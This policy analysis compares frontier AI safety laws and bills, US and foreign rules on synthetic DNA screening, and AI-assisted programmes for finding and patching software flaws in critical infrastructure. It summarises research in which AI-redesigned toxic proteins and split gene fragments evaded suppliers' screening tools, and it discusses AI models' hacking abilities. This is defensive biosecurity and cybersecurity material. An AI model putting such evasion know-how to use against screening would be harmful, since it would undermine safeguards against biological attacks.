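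Neither New York nor California requires an outside check on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how New York legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from RAISE after fierce opposition, while California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Illinois kept its requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Until then, states will mostly rely on the companies' own accounts, backed by penalties for false statements and by employees who come forward.

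### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act covers more models and a wider set of harms than the state laws. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it can designate smaller models as well. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

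A code of practice fills in the detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess risks that include chemical and biological weapons and offensive hacking. Signatories must also report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, the code's shortest reporting deadline, whether or not anyone dies.

The table compares these rules with the 2023 order and with the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill.

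| Rule | Which developers or models it covers | Reporting deadline | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Regular reports; no deadline for incidents | $10,000, or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | Rescinded January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Main duties above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
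| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
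| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Frontier models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for developers that spend at least $1 billion, and more again at $10 billion | Licensed verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | In committee |

California and the EU differ more in their fines than in the duties they impose. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million in California and $300 million in the EU. A large company could treat a California fine as a minor cost, though it might still worry about the publicity or private lawsuits that cite the violation.

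China already has binding AI rules, but they mostly address problems other than biological threats and attacks on infrastructure. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public chatbots capable of influencing public opinion have had to register them and pass a security assessment, much of which concerns political content. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, but they do not impose the kind of duties that California and Europe place on frontier developers. Officials have been planning broader AI legislation since 2023. Their voluntary safety framework lists the misuse of AI to make biological and other weapons as a risk, so a future law could cover it.

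### Trump's order against state laws

The Trump administration opposes many of the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, so the White House turned to an executive order. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order does not cancel any law by itself, since only Congress, or a court that finds a conflict with federal law or the Constitution, can do that.

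White House pressure can still stop a state AI bill. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, and he plans to bring the bill back.

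The industry complains that fifty sets of rules cost too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue that the group, on its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws. Frontier developers face a smaller problem, because the California and New York laws overlap so heavily that a company can usually satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

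### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have tried to settle the dispute with a trade in which developers would accept federal duties and states would give up some of their power to regulate. Their first attempt, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law.

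The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell a new Commerce Department official about serious incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need a federally licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

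The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also close the gap in California's treatment of hacking. It would treat help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available the same way as help with a biological weapon, even if a person directs the attack. Loss of control would be reportable even if no one was injured, whereas California requires an injury. The commerce secretary could suspend a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable 90-day periods on a full one.

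In exchange, states could not impose new duties on AI developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on independent AI audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready.

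The bill has not moved since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan is rewriting it, and her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill.

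### Four objections

Opponents argue that legislation is too slow. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year to publish their frameworks, so even if it were signed in January 2027, that duty would not take effect until 2028. Trump, by contrast, signed his own order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. However, voluntary testing could continue during the one-year wait, and the existing laws mostly leave technical details to frameworks that the companies can revise at any time. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold is less flexible because officials could raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to act again. Anthropic's proposal would let the agency review the criteria every year and possibly add a threshold based on what models can do.

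A common objection is that binding duties burden small companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state rules weigh most on smaller businesses. His examples included conflicting laws on age verification. Such conflicts are a real problem for a small website, but frontier laws exempt almost every small company. Exempting them has risks. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies could one day pose catastrophic risks and might need another law. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue is also exempt from the main duties in California and New York, whereas Anthropic's plan would cover it because of its research spending.

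A deeper disagreement is about evidence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought rules should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI is heading, and he commissioned experts to advise on it. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, including outside testing of models, and CSIS notes that the laws that have passed are the more modest ones. If officials do not know how dangerous the models are, making companies disclose their test results is a sensible way to find out. The same uncertainty is a weaker argument for letting the government stop a release, since a mistaken ban could keep a useful model from hospitals or from people defending a power grid. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring more proof for stronger powers. Officials could require reports from any frontier developer, but the commerce secretary would need a written finding to keep a model suspended, and would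 have to justify it if the company challenged it.

Supporters of binding duties can point to aviation to answer the worry that companies will be less candid with a regulator. American aviation regulators enforce detailed rules, but they also waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a separate system run by NASA. The state AI laws have copied only part of this. California keeps incident reports out of public records, which protects companies from embarrassment, but offers no leniency for reporting. It also fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. New York asks for a description "in detail", and the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials set minimum contents for every framework, which would leave companies less room to protect themselves by promising little.

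## The case for controls on synthetic DNA

Supporters of controls on synthetic DNA would put the safeguard at the point where a supplier turns a sequence in a computer file into a physical molecule. A design cannot infect anyone before then. A check at that point works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a chatbot, a biological design tool or a scientific journal. Duties on AI developers, by contrast, do nothing about a model that someone has already downloaded, and little about one from a company abroad.

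Governments would have fairly few businesses to supervise. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, put the number of known providers worldwide at more than 700, far fewer than the laboratories that buy from them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and RNA an "outstanding biotech governance chokepoint". By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from working out which suppliers would let an order through, so that ordering from any of them risks discovery.

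### How a supplier checks an order

A customer orders DNA by sending a supplier a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for DNA's four nucleotides. Screening software compares the string with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It also compares the protein that the string would produce, because different strings can encode the same protein, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. If the resemblance passes a set threshold, the software flags the order for review.

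Screening can flag orders from customers who mean no harm, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones and vaccine researchers often need a piece of a pathogen. The 2024 federal framework therefore left out sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism or toxin. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it also let suppliers exempt matches that posed no known risk.

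Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the next step from the point of view of a DNA manufacturer, which investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Customer checks were once much weaker. In 2006 The Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the buyer properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts this purchase among the early warnings.

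Companies have also kept separate lists of dangerous sequences. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warned in 2024 that a customer whose order one company refuses can try others, whose lists may be shorter.

### From an industry protocol to a federal condition

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists showed that they could build poliovirus chemically. Private groups wrote the first screening software within a few years. DNA suppliers then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol on how close a match must be, who reviews it and what records to keep. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Gammack calls the consortium's arrangement "largely an honor system", in which one provider's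 failure can undermine everyone else's work.

The Biden administration's framework of April 2024 used federal research funding to promote screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes its two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers to federally funded scientists were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides against lists of regulated agents. From 13 October 2026, they were to check stretches of 50, and to look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity even if no regulated organism contained them. They would also have needed a way to detect short orders that a customer could join together. Three nucleotides encode one amino acid, the building block of proteins, so 50 nucleotides cover only about 16 amino acids, which gives the software much less to recognise than a stretch of 200.

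President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to begin. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that the order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and aimed to extend screening to research without federal money. OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, the old framework's stricter stage was approaching. Officials had promised guidance on how to comply, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that they still had not issued any.

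### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money, directly or through another grant holder, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from an "Adherent Supplier". They must also buy benchtop synthesisers, the machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, only from these suppliers.

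To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener (a service or software system that NIST has verified). The supplier must also confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI, which campaigns against nuclear and biological threats, notes that screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This will make it harder for a supplier to ignore a flag in order to keep a customer.

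The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their screening. The health department will publish a list of Adherent Suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The list will help laboratories comply, but it fits badly with keeping attackers uncertain, since anyone will be able to see which suppliers are missing from it. Some unlisted suppliers may still screen their orders.

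Benchtop synthesisers have been a weak point because their owners can make DNA without ordering it from anyone. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework called for manufacturers to check buyers, track machines that changed hands and sell the machines' special chemicals only to legitimate users. NSTM-6 goes further and will require machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

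The new US policy on synthetic DNA encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines that laboratories already own, but does not require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raises this problem in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch.

A violation can lead to immediate loss of grant funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

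The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with full enforcement in October 2027. Before then, NIST has to write the standards and verify the screeners, but the policy makes those duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether the money will arrive in time. If NIST verifies few screeners by the deadline, laboratories will have few suppliers to choose from.

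### Two identical orders

Suppose that in December 2027 two laboratories order the same 900-nucleotide gene, which encodes part of a bacterial toxin, for vaccine research. One is a university laboratory with a federal grant, and the other belongs to a company funded by private investment. The table shows what the policy requires in each case.

| Step | University laboratory with a federal grant | Privately funded company |
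|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Only an Adherent Supplier | Any supplier, including one that does not screen |
| Check of the sequence | A verified screener compares it with the federal list and flags the toxin | None required |
| Check of the customer | The supplier confirms who is ordering | None required |
| Report | The screener tells federal authorities about the flag | None required |
| Records | The supplier keeps them until at least December 2035 | None required |
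| Penalty for using an unapproved supplier | Loss of grants, for up to five years | None |

The company may well choose the same supplier as the university, and that supplier may screen all customers because running two systems is inconvenient. But NTI stresses that nothing requires the supplier to do so. Other laws still apply to the company, including the Federal Select Agent Program if it holds a listed toxin or pathogen, but that program does not require DNA suppliers to screen orders.

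An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The share of DNA orders outside the policy could be larger, since Mehta and Hopkins list pharmaceutical companies among the main buyers. Neither share measures the danger well, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to worry about losing a research grant. The policy therefore affects such a person mainly by persuading suppliers to screen all their customers.

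### Research that stays on a computer

Executive Order 14292 also led to a policy on dangerous experiments, which the White House released in July 2026. According to Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, one of its principles is that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the others, which are that risks must be monitored across all biomedical research and that researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for reporting them.

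Much of the policy concerns dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy covers projects that plan to create or modify such an agent from a design made on a computer. It exempts purely computational work, including the development of models and software that could design new biological agents, unless that work involves entities of concern.

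Suppose a virologist uses a design tool to find changes that might help a flu virus spread. The computer work is allowed, but the policy applies once the virologist plans to build the virus. Like the DNA rules, it takes effect when the work becomes physical. This avoids restricting a great deal of harmless computing, and a predicted virus may not work anyway. However, a dangerous design can exist legally. If the file reached someone with no federal funding, the main remaining safeguard would be whatever screening that person's DNA supplier chose to do.

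### The open letter and the bills in Congress

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to close this gap (date and text in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). According to FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, the signatories include the heads of the leading AI companies, Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. AI companies gave up little by signing, since the duties would fall on DNA suppliers. The suppliers' signatures are more informative, because responsible suppliers already pay for screening and can lose orders to competitors that do not.

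The letter asks for mandatory record-keeping as well as screening. Someone could divide purchases so that no single order looked alarming, and records would let investigators connect them afterwards. The signatories add that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse" (FAI). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the November policy but worries that an attacker could still spread purchases among several suppliers. Eight years of records would help an investigation, but they would not stop an attack unless someone compared them across suppliers in time.

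Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to the private market. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. According to Gammack, it would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and direct federal agencies to establish a national framework. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)).

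NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills. In its version, the Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners, including on AI-designed sequences. The rules would apply whether or not the buyer had federal funding, and would also cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse in early January, and NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress.

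Unlike most AI bills, controls on synthetic DNA have support from both parties and from the industry they would regulate, but Mehta and Hopkins count congressional gridlock among the main obstacles. California and New York legislators have introduced their own screening bills. Gammack credits California for acting but thinks a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around. Suppliers can ship DNA across state borders in a day, so the case for a single national rule is stronger for them than for AI developers, most of which a large state can regulate by itself.

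### Suppliers abroad

Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require screening by all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, whether or not they receive public money. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, European law will be stricter than American law on screening. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also mandate screening, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

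China and India have no national screening policy, but some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke, belong to the international consortium and say they follow its protocol. Zakaria and colleagues find that only a small fraction of known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. They note that many poorer countries lack a policy, usually because their governments have not yet considered the subject rather than because anyone opposes screening.

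American rules can reach some of these companies through trade. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that customers in the United States buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A foreign supplier that wants their business would have to meet American standards, and would probably not run a second, laxer system for everyone else. They therefore think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

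That estimate counts orders, but an attacker can choose where to place one. Even if half of all orders were well screened, an attacker who found a supplier without good screening could avoid it. The rules would still make an attacker search harder, and might leave only small or unfamiliar companies to choose from. An import rule would have to cover foreign sellers explicitly, as NTI proposes, because private customers in the United States can now buy as freely from a foreign supplier that doesn't screen as from a domestic one.

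### Who pays for screening

Gammack says that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. Requiring all suppliers to screen would remove the advantage of those that don't, at least among companies subject to the same law. But large suppliers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins worry that regulation could protect established companies. They suggest expanding the market in independent screening services, so that a small supplier could hire one instead of building its own system.

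The Common Mechanism, a free tool described in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, gives suppliers a shared basic check. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated system that also works with benchtop machines and keeps orders private, which matters to drug companies with unpatented designs. The paper suggests that free screening could persuade governments that have held back for fear of putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

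Even if the software is free, somebody has to pay the staff who investigate flagged orders. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that somebody also has to fund regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them. Esvelt expects the November policy to add a great deal of work for university biosafety officers as well.

### Sequences that no list contains

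Screening by resemblance depends on dangerous sequences looking like known ones. AI weakens that assumption because a design tool can propose a protein with a similar shape to a known threat but a very different sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested how much this matters.

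Researchers used freely available AI software to redesign known proteins of concern, and the screening tools that DNA suppliers use failed to flag thousands of the new versions. The researchers worked with four DNA companies to update the tools, which greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their original function (*The Paraphrase Project*, the team's summary). Screening companies had installed the fixes before the paper appeared. The test was done entirely on computers, and nobody made the proteins to see whether they would work, so the study does not show how many usable weapons could get past the screening.

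*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case that July, in which a customer orders a redesigned gene in pieces. The test set had about 700,000 pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides, cut from the DNA for 5,505 proteins, and about 170,000 pieces from harmless proteins. At 50 nucleotides, the length in NSTM-6, two of the four tools did about as well as they had on whole genes. A third missed too many dangerous pieces, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of both did better.

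Their measure of success, the Matthews correlation coefficient, runs from −1 to 1 and takes account of both kinds of mistake:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that a tool labels correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it misses. Suppose a tool screens 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences. If it flags 90 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the harmless ones, it scores 0.8. If it flags 75 of the dangerous ones and 25 of the harmless ones, it scores 0.5. At 50 nucleotides the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, so both a supplier's choice of tool and NIST's tests will matter.

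The result is reassuring about pieces but is weaker evidence about redesigned proteins in general, because the researchers used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already caught whole. Wittmann and colleagues also cite a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggests that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and escape the updated software. They expect this to change as design tools improve, and say that existing screening will stop working if AI can design functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

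*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that software should predict what a sequence does, whether or not it resembles anything on a list. It argues that physics and chemistry allow only a small part of the vast number of possible proteins to function, and that a model could learn the patterns those proteins share. Development would start with toxins, the easiest case, and move on to more complicated ways of causing disease. No supplier can use such a system yet, and Wittmann and colleagues do not know whether such a system alone could ever judge a highly engineered piece of 50 nucleotides. They think a reliable decision would probably also need information about the customer and other orders. Customer checks and records therefore become more important as AI improves, and those are the parts of screening that a private buyer in the United States can still legally avoid.

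## The case for helping infrastructure defenders first

A biological attacker who needs synthetic DNA has to get it from a supplier, so screening suppliers can work. Hackers need little beyond a computer and an internet connection. People who want to help defenders first therefore concentrate on the systems that hackers attack. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can do so for the hospital as readily as for a ransomware gang, and once the hospital has fixed the flaw, the gang can no longer use it.

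Owners have some advantages over attackers. A software company can give a model its complete source code, which outsiders may not have, and can scan a new version before any customer installs it. One fix by a supplier can protect thousands of customers. But an attacker may need only one overlooked flaw, so owners have to be thorough as well as quick.

Any head start for defenders will be short. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many competitors would have models as good at hacking as its Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards. The value of early access therefore depends on how much defenders fix in that time.

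### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Suppose Larch 4, the invented model from earlier, scans a program that lets engineers log in to pumps and boilers from home, and reports that a specially written message lets a stranger in without a password. Models sometimes report flaws that do not exist or that no attacker could reach, so this flaw is only a candidate until someone validates it by reproducing the attack on a test copy.

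The finder then tells the program's maker privately, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) describes the usual convention, in which the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. In the meantime the maker writes the patch and checks that it breaks nothing else. It may also warn other affected companies under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date. Embargoes have no legal force, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two that failed in one week of October 2026. In one case somebody reported a batch of Linux flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one.

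Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions, see what changed, and attack anyone who has not updated. According to Hackaday, AI has cut the time from published details to a working attack to hours. Many owners need months to apply a patch. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems (Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026)). The workload is also growing. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) counts 622 flaws in that month's release, 62 of them critical.

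The US government can order its own civilian agencies to fix security flaws quickly. On Friday 30 October 2026, CISA gave them until Monday to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting in an Ivanti remote-access product (Help Net Security, *CISA to federal agencies*, 2026). The order did not apply to private hospitals that use the same product.

### Why plants are slow to patch

Patching is harder for a water plant than for an office that can restart its laptops overnight, because the plant runs day and night and the computer that needs the patch may control the pressure in the mains or the dose of chlorine. Operators often wait for a planned shutdown, which at a power station may come once a year or less. They may also wait for the equipment's maker to confirm that the patch works with the plant's own settings, because a controller that responds late could cause an accident even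 without an attack. Some controllers are decades old, and their makers no longer write patches for them. An operator can then put the equipment behind a firewall, switch off remote access or watch for unusual commands.

Some systems are vulnerable because they are poorly configured, not because their code is faulty. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controllers they attacked in that campaign were reachable from the internet, and many still had the factory password, 1111. Someone with time to change a password would have helped Aliquippa more than an AI model that found many new software flaws.

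### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started the largest early-access programme on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

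In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including more from power, water and healthcare. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing these partners makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people per fix, but it leaves small utilities waiting for their suppliers to make fixes.

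The programme has found old and serious flaws. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That total comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

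Fixes are harder to find, at least in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of that count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck.

| Open-source flaws at 2 November 2026 | Number |
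|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left in the ledger without 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Of these, reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The fixes amount to 0.6% of the candidates, but many candidates are unchecked. A fairer figure is 4% of the 5,276 that remain in the ledger. Even this may be too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because the 90-day period had barely begun. That period has since ended for those reports, but the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November.

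The main constraint is the number of people available to check and fix flaws. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which left the checking to people who were already overworked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a tool that a vast number of programs use to transfer data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities. Companies with paid engineers do better. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

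The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, says Anthropic has withheld the details others need to check its figures, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, keeping the model private gave defenders a smaller head start than Anthropic suggests, because attackers could have used other models. However, Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks, which is evidence against his view of the model.

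In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals and created three levels of access. Infrastructure operators can apply for the Defense tier, which covers work such as responding to an intrusion. The Red Team tier adds authorised practice attacks. The Specialized tier has the fewest safeguards and is for the few organisations that may test safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic vets members of this tier together with the US government, which resembles the joint choice of trusted partners under Trump's June order. The order sets no minimum time between those partners' access and the public release, so a developer could give them only a few days.

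### Section 2 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order covers AI models, and section 2 covers the systems they might attack. Most tasks in section 2 had a 30-day deadline. The Pentagon and the committee for national security systems had to make cyber defence a priority, and CISA had to do the same for civilian agencies through binding directives. CISA also had to help states, local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools. Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House budget office had to look for grant money for AI tools that detect them. The government also had 60 days to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

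These efforts depend on money that Congress has already approved. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that it is unclear how CISA would pay for more services to states and local authorities. CISA has issued a directive telling agencies to fix flaws in order of demonstrable risk. Its revised deadlines start at three days for high-risk flaws, according to SC Media, but they generally do not bind private companies.

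Some states are also helping. In August, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to find flaws in, and respond to attacks on, state systems and critical infrastructure. New York's financial regulator has advised banks and insurers to review whether they need to patch faster, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley on Mondaq.

### How Gold Eagle works

Treasury houses the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, and runs it with CISA and the Pentagon. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, presented it in July. Trump has since fired him and appointed Kirsten Davies, a former security chief at Unilever (Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*).

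Suppose that a power company and a hospital group, both early users of Larch 4, find the same flaw in the program for logging in from home. If they use Gold Eagle, their reports would go through roughly these steps:

1. Each organisation sends in a report. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a research centre that the federal government funds, helped build the intake system.
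2. Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real and merges the two reports. Officials have not explained the method, but reports are normally duplicates if they lead to the same faulty code, so that one patch stops both attacks.
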